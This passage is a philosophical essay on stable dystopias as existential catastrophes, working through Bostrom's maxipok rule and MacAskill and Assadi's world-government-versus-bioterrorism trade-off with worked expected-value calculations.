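# Stable dystopia and the trade-off between survival and flourishing

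## What a lasting dystopia is and how it differs from extinction

A stable dystopia is a lasting state in which humanity survives but its future is far worse than it could have been, with little prospect of escape. On some views, two very different futures fit this description. In one, a dictatorship takes over the whole world, watches people closely enough to stop revolts before they start, and passes power from ruler to ruler for thousands of years. In the other, the world is peaceful and fairly comfortable, but it develops no new technology, builds no settlements beyond Earth, and offers every generation much the same life until the ageing sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Most people would readily call the dictatorship a catastrophe. The peaceful world is a harder case because many people would be glad to live in it, and whatever is wrong with it lies in what never happens there.

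Philosophers who study threats to humanity's whole future class outcomes like these with extinction as existential catastrophes, events that end humanity or permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a good future. The grouping matters in practice because some safeguards against extinction, such as worldwide surveillance or a strong world government, could also make lasting tyranny or stagnation more likely. Whether such a safeguard is worth having depends on the size of the risks and on what one means by "survival", which people who argue about the question often define differently.

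### Bostrom's classes of existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A risk counted as existential if it was both global and "terminal", which meant either annihilation or a crippling with no way back. The condition about recovery does a lot of work here. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would be horrific, and Bostrom still filed both under endurable risks, on the ground that humanity could eventually recover. (For the people such a regime murdered, it would of course be terminal.)

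Bostrom then named four ways things could go wrong. In a bang, humanity suddenly goes extinct. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a civilization with capacities far beyond ours. In a shriek, humanity reaches posthumanity but achieves only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

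Both futures described above resemble entries on this list, but in different categories. The crunches include a misguided world government that stops technological progress. Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from insurrection, and he cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type. Stagnation might not need a world government, since progress has stood still for long periods in many places without one. The shrieks include a repressive totalitarian regime, in which an intolerant world government has advanced technology but chooses to realize very little of the good it could do. The classification depends on technology and hardly at all on cruelty. Bostrom thought that shrieks had substantial probability and that a crunch was much less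 likely than a bang, though these were rough personal judgements not based on a model.

Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, dropped the colourful names and tightened the definition. An existential risk now threatens either that intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The new classes turn on technological maturity, by which Bostrom means capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum:

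- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives and never gets there, because civilization collapses for good, or collapses and recovers over and over, or levels off on a plateau.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity gets there, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

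"Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw afterwards. Bostrom uses "dismally" to mean that the outcome realizes only a small part of the value that was available. A future full of contented minds could still be dismal in this sense if they were far less happy than they might have been.

A world dictatorship can fall into either of two classes. If the regime blocks technological change, the result is a plateau, and Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. If the regime lets technology mature and then uses it badly, the result is a flawed realization. The trade-off with safety also appears in this paper. Bostrom argues that humanity may need global coordination and surveillance to avoid some easily made and enormously destructive technology, but he warns in a footnote that coordination strong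 enough to monitor everyone would, without adequate safeguards, bring very significant existential risks of its own, namely stagnation or repressive totalitarian rule.

The argument for counting a peaceful plateau as an existential catastrophe rests on how much human life the future could hold. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of normal length. Bostrom's lower estimates are 10^34 life-years for biological humans spread across the reachable universe and 10^54 for minds that run on computers. A civilization that stayed on Earth would therefore have at most one part in 10^16 of even the biological figure. On the website *Existential Risk*, Bostrom concludes that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe.

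This holds only if additional happy lives add value in proportion to their number, whenever they occur, which Bostrom openly assumes as a simplification. Someone who thinks that what matters is how well life goes for whoever happens to exist has much less reason to mourn the plateau, but still has reason to mourn the dictatorship, because the people under it are suffering. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a forum post about the vocabulary of people who give great weight to the far future, argues that a civilization that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies would count as an existential catastrophe, even though nobody alive might recognise it as one. Arepo would rather ask separately how much life the future contains and how good that life is. This complaint about the word "existential" seems right, but it doesn't weaken the underlying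 comparison for anyone who accepts Bostrom's assumption about value.

### Dystopias by who wants them

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization is intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord divides these dystopias into three kinds by whether the people in them want them. A reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, explains the three kinds with examples.

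An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard example, and North Korea is arguably a local case. Ord treats the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as proof that a state can grow into an empire and still keep extreme control over its citizens, but he doubts that either had the means to build a lasting dystopia.

Incentives can sustain an undesired dystopia, even though nobody wants it. The entry uses a toy example from the writer Scott Alexander. Everyone in a society must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. A person who refuses to take part in a killing breaks the second rule and becomes the next target. So each citizen, acting alone, does best to comply, and the system survives although all of them hate it.

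A desired dystopia is the strangest of Ord's kinds because most of its inhabitants approve of it. In an example from Bostrom, people hand over more and more of their activity to AI systems or digital copies of human minds, which turn out to have no conscious experience. The society could be rich and intricate, and its members could insist that their lives were worth living, but nothing would go well or badly for any of them.

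The meaning of "little prospect of escape" depends on the kind of dystopia. In an enforced dystopia, people want to get out and the regime stops them. In Alexander's society, there is no regime to overthrow, but people have no way to stop all at once. In a desired dystopia, nobody wants to leave. The peaceful, stagnant world would presumably be of this last kind, if it is a dystopia at all, which depends on moral theory. The EA Forum entry notes that a world in which everyone always lived like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might count as a dystopia for a classical utilitarian, because so much more happiness was attainable. Conversely, someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might see no catastrophe in the unconscious society.

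### How bad, how long, and whether anyone can leave

Bostrom's definition uses the imprecise words "permanent" and "drastic". Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests possible definitions against invented cases. The cases also help distinguish three properties that discussions of dystopia tend to conflate: how bad a state is, how long it lasts, and whether people can leave it.

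An event can be extremely bad without doing lasting damage. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, during the 21st century, creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all, more people than the expected total for the whole period after 2200. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and from 2200 on things are back to normal. The total loss of value could be as great as that from extinction. Greaves inclines towards a definition of "existential catastrophe" that excludes this case by requiring a permanent loss. The dangers that actually worry people would make the whole future worse, so a definition that picks those out is more useful. Under this definition, some of the worst things that could happen would not be existential catastrophes.

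Duration and escape come apart less obviously. In another of Greaves's cases a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is a chance of around 1% that somebody overthrows it. Now suppose that one defines humanity's "potential" as the best future still possible. The best future is still possible, so potential has not fallen and no catastrophe has occurred. Greaves rejects this, reasonably enough, and concludes that what counts is the shift of probability from much better futures to much worse ones. That leads to a definition in terms of expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Write E for the expected value of the future before an event, E(C) for its expected value given that the event happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. The event is an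 existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction and the loss is permanent. Greaves leaves α vague on purpose: 90% would do, and so would 50%.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose extinction has a value of 0, the expected value before the takeover is 100, and the future is worth 2 if the dictatorship lasts and 100 if people overthrow it. With a 1% chance of overthrow, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. The loss is about 97, which is a catastrophe on any reasonable α. With a 30% chance of overthrow, the expected value is about 31 and the loss about 69, which is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. If life under the regime is worse than no life at all, its value is negative and the loss can exceed that of extinction. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*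 that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly worse.

People may also be unable to escape a dystopia without knowing it. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and a resistance movement still hopes to win within its members' lifetimes. Intuitively, the catastrophe happens at the takeover. If the public later learns the truth, people will expect a much worse future, but their discovery doesn't change how the future will go. To get this result, Greaves calculates E(C) based on what the event would cause rather than what it would be evidence for.

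In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord says that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if it is possible to break out of and doesn't last for millions of years. It is one if, when the regime ends, humanity is much more likely than before to slide into extinction or collapse rather than recover its prospects. If all of humanity's chances are still open, the episode was a "dark age". By this standard, a tyranny could last five centuries and still be a dark age, while fifty years of tyranny could be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed what humanity needed to recover.

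Arepo objects that if "unrecoverable" is a matter of probability, it no longer picks out a distinct category. Every serious setback changes the odds of a good long-term future a little, and on pessimistic assumptions we may already be in a state with low odds. I think Arepo is right that there is no sharp boundary, and Greaves more or less concedes this by leaving α vague. The vagueness matters a great deal for moderate losses, but it makes no difference for a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow.

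Lock-in happens when civilization enters a state, whether of values, institutions or power, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses the term in much this way, and its examples include a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. The locked-in state need not be bad, since people could lock in a good constitution as well as a tyranny.

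Peaceful stagnation is in one respect harder to make permanent than a dictatorship, because no authority enforces it. Bostrom notes that the longer the period considered, the more likely it is that something ends the stagnation, leading either to technological maturity or to collapse. Stagnation may also have no clear starting point. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* extends the term "existential catastrophe" to slow-moving cases without a visible moment of disaster. Greaves, however, remarks that never settling space is naturally described as a non-event, and so perhaps not as a catastrophe, unless a particular event had made settlement much less likely.

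### Maxipok and the meaning of survival

In the 2002 paper, and again in 2013, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The case for it is that so many future lives are at stake that few other projects could do as much expected good. Even with the conservative figure of 10^16 future lives, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

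Bostrom put limits on the maxipok rule from the start. He meant it for action out of impersonal concern for humankind, called it "not a principle of absolute validity", and recognised moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes him as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. Arepo complains that people have since come to treat maxipok as something like a principle rather than a rule of thumb, without any rigorous defence.

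What does the rule say about a safeguard that protects survival and makes dystopia likelier? People sometimes assume that maxipok recommends survival at any price. It doesn't, because a stable dystopia is already an existential catastrophe and so falls outside the OK outcomes. Consider two safeguards, again with invented numbers:

| | Extinction | Stable dystopia | OK outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10% | 5% | 85% |
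| Safeguard A | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| Safeguard B | 4% | 8% | 88% |

If only extinction matters, A and B are equally good, and both are better than doing nothing, because each raises the chance of survival from 90% to 96%. Maxipok rejects A because it lowers the risk of extinction by six points but raises the risk of dystopia by nine. It accepts B, which also makes dystopia more likely, because the total risk of catastrophe falls. The rule therefore forbids securing survival by making dystopia certain, but it allows a smaller increase in the risk of dystopia if the total risk still falls.

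Survival and flourishing conflict for someone whose only goal is to prevent human extinction. Much of this conflict disappears for a follower of maxipok, because extinction and lasting dystopia both count as existential catastrophes. Some conflict remains because the rule treats all existential catastrophes alike, so a comfortable plateau counts as much as a tyranny worse than death. Bostrom acknowledges that catastrophes differ and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

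Other losses are lasting but too small to be "drastic". A safeguard might make the future a few per cent worse for ever without making it a dystopia, for example through somewhat more authoritarian institutions or a narrower range of cultures. Every such future is still an OK outcome, so maxipok gives the loss no weight. *Beyond Existential Risk* bases its case against maxipok on this kind of loss.

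## A strong world government against bioterrorism: the trade-off in numbers

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which William MacAskill and Guive Assadi wrote for the research organisation Forethought, describes a thought experiment in which advanced bioweapons let a small terrorist group kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Without one, there is a 1% chance that bioterrorists wipe out humanity this century. A world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity, put citizens under more authoritarian control from then on, and lower the value of civilization by 5% at all later times.

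Under maxipok, the government is the better choice because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%, and the 5% loss doesn't count. MacAskill and Assadi call the government the worse choice.

### The calculation

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into a part that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe and a part that comes from changing how good the future is without one. Their formula is

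EV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

Here x is the action under consideration, and b is a baseline in which one does nothing useful. EV is the expected value x adds over b. Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and b. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future under x and b if no such catastrophe happens.

If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected value of the future is PxKx with the action and PbKb without it. The difference between them is PxKx − PbKb, and adding and subtracting PxKb splits it into the formula's two terms. MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the existential impact and Px(Kx − Kb) the trajectory impact.

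If an undamaged future has a value of 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95 for the world government. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so the total is −0.04. The government therefore lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

(The split between the two terms is partly a convention. One could value the extra survival at the new, lower quality of life, and get +0.0095 and −0.0495 instead. The total is the same.)

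The size of the future, which usually supports maxipok, doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides. On Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could hold 10^16 lives, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth 10^14 lives in expectation, while a permanent 5% loss across the same future is equivalent to losing 5 × 10^14 lives. A larger future therefore increases the importance of avoiding small permanent losses as much as it increases the importance of preventing extinction.

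### When the safeguard is worth its price

Write r0 for the risk of catastrophe without a safeguard, r1 for the risk with it, and c for the fraction of the future's value that the safeguard costs. If catastrophe has a value of zero, one should adopt the safeguard only if

(1 − r1)(1 − c) > 1 − r0.

If the safeguard removes the risk completely, r1 is zero and the condition reduces to r0 > c. The break-even risk, above which a safeguard is worth the loss of flourishing, is therefore 5% for the world government. If some risk remains, the break-even level rises to c + r1 − c × r1. Solving the condition for c gives the acceptable loss, c < (r0 − r1)/(1 − r1). For example, humanity should give up at most 1% of the future's value to remove a 1% risk entirely.

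| Risk before | Risk after | Permanent loss | Value without safeguard | Value with safeguard | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 5% | 0.99 | 0.95 | No government |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | Government |
| 10% | 6% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.893 | No government |
| 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.995 | Government |

So with an original risk of 10%, the government becomes the better option, worth 0.05 more than going without it. Going without is better again if the government is only moderately good at stopping terrorists. Unrelated dangers don't change which option is better, because the value of each is multiplied by the same chance of surviving them.

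The 1% in the example is the risk *this century*. Suppose instead that terrorists would pose the same risk in every later century, and that the government would remove it each time. The chance of surviving six such centuries without the government is 0.99^6, or about 94%, which is below 95%. A permanent government that causes a fixed loss of value looks much better if the threat is also permanent. The case against it holds only if the danger passes within about five centuries, perhaps because people develop good defences against pathogens.

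How long the loss lasts matters even more. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve of value over time. The area under the curve is the value of the future, and the area between the old curve and the new one is the value of changing it. A permanent 5% loss lowers the whole curve, while a 5% loss that lasts a century lowers only the beginning. If Earth remains habitable for a billion years and every century is worth the same, the temporary loss is 5% of one ten-millionth of the total, or 5 × 10^−9. The gain of 0.01 from avoiding extinction is two million times larger, so the government is clearly worth having.

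Most people would be unsure which of these two cases they were in. If the loss has a probability p of being permanent and otherwise fades within a century or so, the expected loss is about 5% × p. For a 1% risk, the government is then worth having if p is below 20%. The answer therefore depends on whether any political arrangement can last for millions of years, with or without AI to enforce it.

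The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection to the case for reducing existential risk. He argues, according to a forum *Summary*, that if risk stays high in later centuries, the future will probably be short, so halving the risk in this century adds less than people suppose. This doesn't make the world government a better trade, because a shorter future reduces the gain in survival and the permanent loss in the same proportion. A shorter future could change the result for a loss that lasts one century, but only if the expected future were about five centuries, which would require a risk of around 20% in each century.

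Two of the inputs are more doubtful than the arithmetic. One is the assumption that extinction has a value of zero. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggests that extinction is unusual because its effects clearly last, while those of most other actions fade. MacAskill replied that even if a biological catastrophe killed everyone, another technological species would probably evolve in the time Earth has left. Bostrom had earlier called this "very far from certain", since the catastrophe might also kill the great apes and our other close relatives. He added that a successor species might lack the qualities we value.

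If MacAskill is right, extinction would not destroy all of the future's value. Let z be the value of what follows extinction, as a fraction of the value of an undamaged human future. For a safeguard that removes the risk completely, the break-even risk becomes c/(1 − z). If z is one half, the world government would need to remove a risk of 10%, rather than 5%, to break even. If the catastrophe is instead a lasting tyranny worse than death, z is negative and the break-even risk falls.

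The other doubtful input is the 5%, which MacAskill and Assadi stipulate without trying to measure it. It might have the wrong sign. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses the danger of an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, much as competitive pressure, rather than anyone's decision, brought about agriculture. Assadi says that a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could in principle prevent this. If neither of the last two is available, a world government might both improve the expected future and protect it from terrorists, in which case there would be no trade-off.

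### Beckstead, Bostrom and trajectory changes

The objection to maxipok predates the example. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead accepted Bostrom's argument that the far future matters enormously, but pointed out that it doesn't follow that preventing existential catastrophe is the best way to improve it. Beckstead called a lasting change in how the world develops a "trajectory change", and distinguished it from benefits that soon fade and from progress that only arrives earlier. Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, but there are also much smaller ones.

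The QWERTY keyboard is a small example of this mechanism. People adopted it because it suited typewriters, others learned it because everyone else used it, and now switching isn't worth the trouble. Beckstead also imagined a constitution that inefficiently favours some classes of people and that only a large supermajority can amend. The supermajority never forms, so the future stays some fraction worse than it could have been. This is very close to the world government that MacAskill and Assadi describe, except that Beckstead's example involves no terrorists.

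Bostrom replied that the concept of existential catastrophe already covers many trajectory changes. As for the rest, he remarked that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be correct, until it becomes something like "do what is best", which is true but useless. Whether a simple rule is worth keeping depends on how the possible futures are distributed. He conceded that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and might affect the long-term outcome continuously too. This is a substantial concession, because values and coordination are what a world government would change.

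### Dichotomy

*Beyond Existential Risk* turns Bostrom's remark about the distribution of futures into an explicit claim called Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, the probability is concentrated in two clusters of possible futures, one at low or near-zero value and the other at high value, with very little in between. Dichotomy also includes the claim that nothing we do can move the outcome outside these two clusters.

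If Dichotomy is true, the scenario in the thought experiment can't happen, because our choice can't make a surviving civilization settle at 95% of its potential. The world government either leaves the future in the good cluster, with almost no loss of value, or moves it into the bad one. In the formula, Kx is nearly equal to Kb whatever we do, so the trajectory impact is close to zero. MacAskill and Assadi accept that maxipok follows from Dichotomy with two modest further assumptions: that we can change the probability of the bad cluster, and that moves within a cluster are tiny compared with the distance between clusters.

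This would defend maxipok without necessarily justifying the world government. Suppose that forming the government carries a 5% chance of a lasting tyranny worth nothing and otherwise loses no value. The expected value is still 0.95, but the chance of existential catastrophe rises from 1% to 5%, so someone who follows maxipok will reject the government. A defender of maxipok who believes in Dichotomy therefore still needs to estimate how likely unification is to turn totalitarian.

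Dichotomy looks doubtful on its face, because a dictator with permanent power over the world could presumably make it as good as possible, as bad as possible, or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi take three arguments for Dichotomy seriously but reject them all.

**Convergence on the good.** Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough while others fly past. Similarly, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might reach 90%, given time to think and correct its mistakes. If so, a mildly authoritarian world government would be a temporary flaw.

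Somebody has to want to correct the flaw. An immortal dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or could avoid hearing good arguments because they might be persuasive. A cleverer version of the argument is that people's selfish wants run out as they get richer, while the good they can do with more resources doesn't, so even people with a weak concern for morality would eventually spend nearly everything on it. But plenty of other wants never run out. Some people might want to collect star systems, and a group of people who each want to be the richest can absorb any amount of wealth. Others might have strong but mistaken moral convictions, and fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

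One commenter on the EA Forum summary of *Against Maxipok* partly defends convergence. People who want to do whatever is right, rather than to help chickens in particular, have a reason to pool their evidence about what is right. Their opinions should then converge, and so should the futures they build. This seems correct for such people, but it doesn't apply to a dictator who doesn't care what is right. A government that has reduced moral diversity has also reduced the variety of opinion available to pool.

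**Bounded value.** Perhaps there is a ceiling on how good the future can be, low enough that almost any decent civilization comes close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who live in peace, with nature restored and science still advancing. Few of us would swap a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling would explain this preference, and it would also avoid the awkward conclusion that one should make huge sacrifices for tiny chances of astronomical rewards.

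To express such a view, they make value an increasing function of total wellbeing that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. In an invented example, an undamaged future has a total wellbeing of 3 on some suitable scale, so its value is tanh(3), or 0.9951. If the world government cuts wellbeing by 5%, the value falls to tanh(2.85), or 0.9933. This loss of under 0.2% is well below 1%, so the government is worth having after all. But if the undamaged future has a total wellbeing of only 0.5, the same 5% cut lowers value by about 4.3%, and the government is again not worth having. The result depends on where the ceiling is. It has to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to end up near it, and high enough that we aren't near it already, or there would be little reason to care about the long-term future.

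A ceiling on value would also have the strange consequence that the value of what we do today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were and how many happy aliens there are. If there are very many aliens, our actions affect such a small stretch of the curve that it is practically straight, and the ceiling makes no difference to our decisions.

The most serious difficulty is suffering. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so badness probably has no limit, even if goodness does. (The paper illustrates this with people who risk a hell ten times as large for a chance at a painless end to civilization. It has them gamble if that chance is below 10%, which looks like a slip, since on the paper's own reasoning the chance would have to exceed 90%.) Bad futures could then lie anywhere from slightly below zero to arbitrarily far below it, so they no longer form a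 cluster. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so even a minuscule chance that someone fills them with suffering could outweigh all the good that is possible. Extinction would then seem good, which does not support maxipok.

A commenter doubts that such hells are likely, because people whose lives were that bad could choose to end them. The commenter makes an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. But a sufficiently bad regime might take away the choice.

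**The best uses of resources.** MacAskill and Assadi imagine a use of matter and energy that produces vastly more value than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them. They call its product valorium. If happiness is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. In their precise version, the near-best uses are on average over a thousand times as valuable as the other worthwhile ones. A civilization that makes valorium would have an excellent future, and even a pleasant one that doesn't would be worth close to nothing in comparison.

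The comparison has to be with what future people will probably do, and the evidence there is thin. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless is not good evidence, since most are not cars either, and General Motors still makes cars. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. The two findings are compatible, since holding a newborn could be enormously better than eating ice cream while holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

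Intuitions about trade-offs count somewhat against the claim. Given a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best experience physically possible followed by ten years of nothing much, most people would take the first option, or at least hesitate. This suggests that we don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best we know. But we may just lack imagination. Terrible pain was useful in our evolution because an animal can lose its life in minutes, while equally intense joy had no comparable use. Other kinds of mind might be capable of far more intense joy. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems about right given how little anyone knows.

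### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else, a future can still have intermediate value, because different groups may control different parts of space and only some of them may produce valorium. If valorium-makers hold 40% of the resources, the future is worth about 40% of the maximum. Reducing their share to 38% would lose about 5% of the future's value, the same loss as in the example. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that people alive now could shift such shares by giving better moral outlooks slightly more representation when space settlement begins.

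A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that division could have the opposite effect if there are very many groups. If each group independently has a 30% chance of using its resources well, the share of resources used well will typically be between about 15% and 45% with ten equal groups, but nearly always within a percentage point or so of 30% with ten thousand. Almost all surviving futures are then worth about the same, so the thing to worry about is extinction before the groups spread out.

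The commenter is right about the averaging, but it only removes differences that are independent of one another. A world government that shaped every group before they separated could lower the chance for all of them at once, say from 30% to 28.5%, and that loss would occur in practically every future. So the commenter's argument works only if the average is very hard to influence.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general reply is that nobody knows whether civilizations converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how good valorium would be. Averaging a distribution that has two clusters with others that don't puts plenty of probability in the middle.

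Suppose that the world government gains 0.01 and loses nothing if Dichotomy is true, but loses 0.04 overall if it is false. Forming it is then better in expectation only if the probability of Dichotomy is above 80%. Very few people who have thought about these questions could honestly claim to be that confident.

The figure assumes that equally much is at stake whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best futures are ten times as valuable when it is true, a probability of about 29% is enough. MacAskill and Assadi anticipate this argument and object that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. They also think the argument proves too much. Someone who gives extra weight to a theory on which the best uses are a thousand times better should give even more to one on which they are a hundred thousand times better. The most extravagant theory would then always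 get the most weight, unless confidence falls as fast as the stakes rise.

### What critics made of the paper

Some of the published criticism concerns whether anybody held the view under attack. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, an archive page on the EA Forum, objects that calling maxipok false is a "type error". Maxipok is a heuristic, and the way to judge a heuristic is by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that people might use. What can be false is "strong maxipok", the claim that practically everyone who pursues the impartial good should adopt it as a guiding principle. (Cotton-Barratt rejects that claim too, on the ground that other heuristics may work better.)

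This is a fair description of what Bostrom proposed. He defended the rule as an aid to setting priorities, because altruism is scarce and people shouldn't waste it on feel-good projects. A donor choosing between charities may do well to follow the rule even if it is sometimes wrong. But forming a world government is a single, probably irreversible decision with large effects on both survival and the quality of the future, which is a strong reason to do the full calculation.

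Cotton-Barratt also thinks that the paper's case is easier to make because it requires such a strong form of Dichotomy. A weaker form holds that *most* lock-ins that would keep us from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok covers them. If the weaker form is true, the 5% loss is unrepresentative, and permanent authoritarian control would usually lose far more of the future's value. That supports maxipok as a general guide, but it makes the world government look worse here. Another comment on *Against Maxipok* makes the similar point that a future without some thorough, shared process for working out what to do with it would probably achieve very little of its possible value, since there are so many ways to get something important wrong.

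The objection that matters most in practice is that the paper doesn't show that its alternatives are better. Cotton-Barratt accuses it of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending an easy claim and then acting as if you had proved a harder one. A few counterexamples show that maxipok isn't always right, but not that someone who tries to improve values and institutions will do more good than someone who works on preventing pandemics. Another commenter argues that the United States, China and Russia might well agree not to end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values or procedures to lock in. This is a good argument for treaties against bioweapons but a poor one for a world government, which no one could found without first settling those disagreements.

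### Delaying or improving the lock-in

If the 5% comes from locking in a flawed institution, one might try to keep the protection without the lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi suggest two approaches. The first is to delay irreversible decisions, for example through international agreements that slow the development of advanced AI, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or reauthorization clauses, under which a major law or treaty expires unless the parties renew it. The second is to improve what gets locked in by spreading power so that no single country or company dominates, encouraging moral reflection beforehand, and keeping would-be dictators away from the drafting.

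MacAskill and Assadi propose reauthorization clauses mainly for agreements on digital beings and space, but the idea fits the world government well. Suppose that its charter lapses after thirty years unless the member states vote to renew it. If the clause works, the loss of value lasts for decades, and decades hardly count beside the whole future. Let s be the probability that it works. The expected permanent loss is 5% × (1 − s), which is below 1% only if s is above 80%. A clause that has a 60% chance of working still leaves an expected loss of 2%, twice what it is worth paying to remove a 1% risk. (This also assumes that the danger has passed when the government lapses. If it hasn't, the members face the original choice again.)

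An 80% chance of working is high for a legal clause, because the government it is supposed to restrain would be the strongest in history and no outside power could enforce the expiry date. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for only ten years, uses that time to develop the means of holding on for another twenty, and within those twenty years acquires AI capable of making the regime permanent. A time limit in the original grant of power would not stop such a dictator. The clause is most likely to work if the member states keep real power of their own, including armed forces and control over the government's budget. But these arrangements might make the government worse at catching terrorists. If the risk fell only from 1% to 0.5% as a result, the highest acceptable permanent loss would be about 0.5%.

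Delaying the decision for ten years would also reduce the future's expected value, but only by about 0.1% if the 1% risk is spread evenly over the century. Governments determined to unify anyway should therefore be willing to wait a decade if the extra deliberation would cut the permanent loss from 5% to 4.9%. To make unification better than having no world government, the deliberation would have to cut that loss to about 0.9%.

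## Political unification and the risk of lasting totalitarian rule

The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example reduces the future's value by 5% because it stays somewhat authoritarian for ever. A government that ruled everyone could also become far more oppressive than its founders intended. The economist Bryan Caplan examines this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He calls world government the most dangerous political development and worries that fear of other catastrophes could bring it about.

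In Caplan's account, totalitarian regimes try to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. Most people don't want to change like this, so the regime relies on police terror, an official ideology, a single party, and control of the media, the army and the economy. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. Authoritarian regimes, which mostly want obedience, have been much more common than totalitarian ones and have usually lasted longer.

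### How totalitarian regimes ended

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and only military defeat ended it. Caplan finds that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator. Hitler's generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, and Caplan thinks Hitler would have stayed in power for life if he had followed one.

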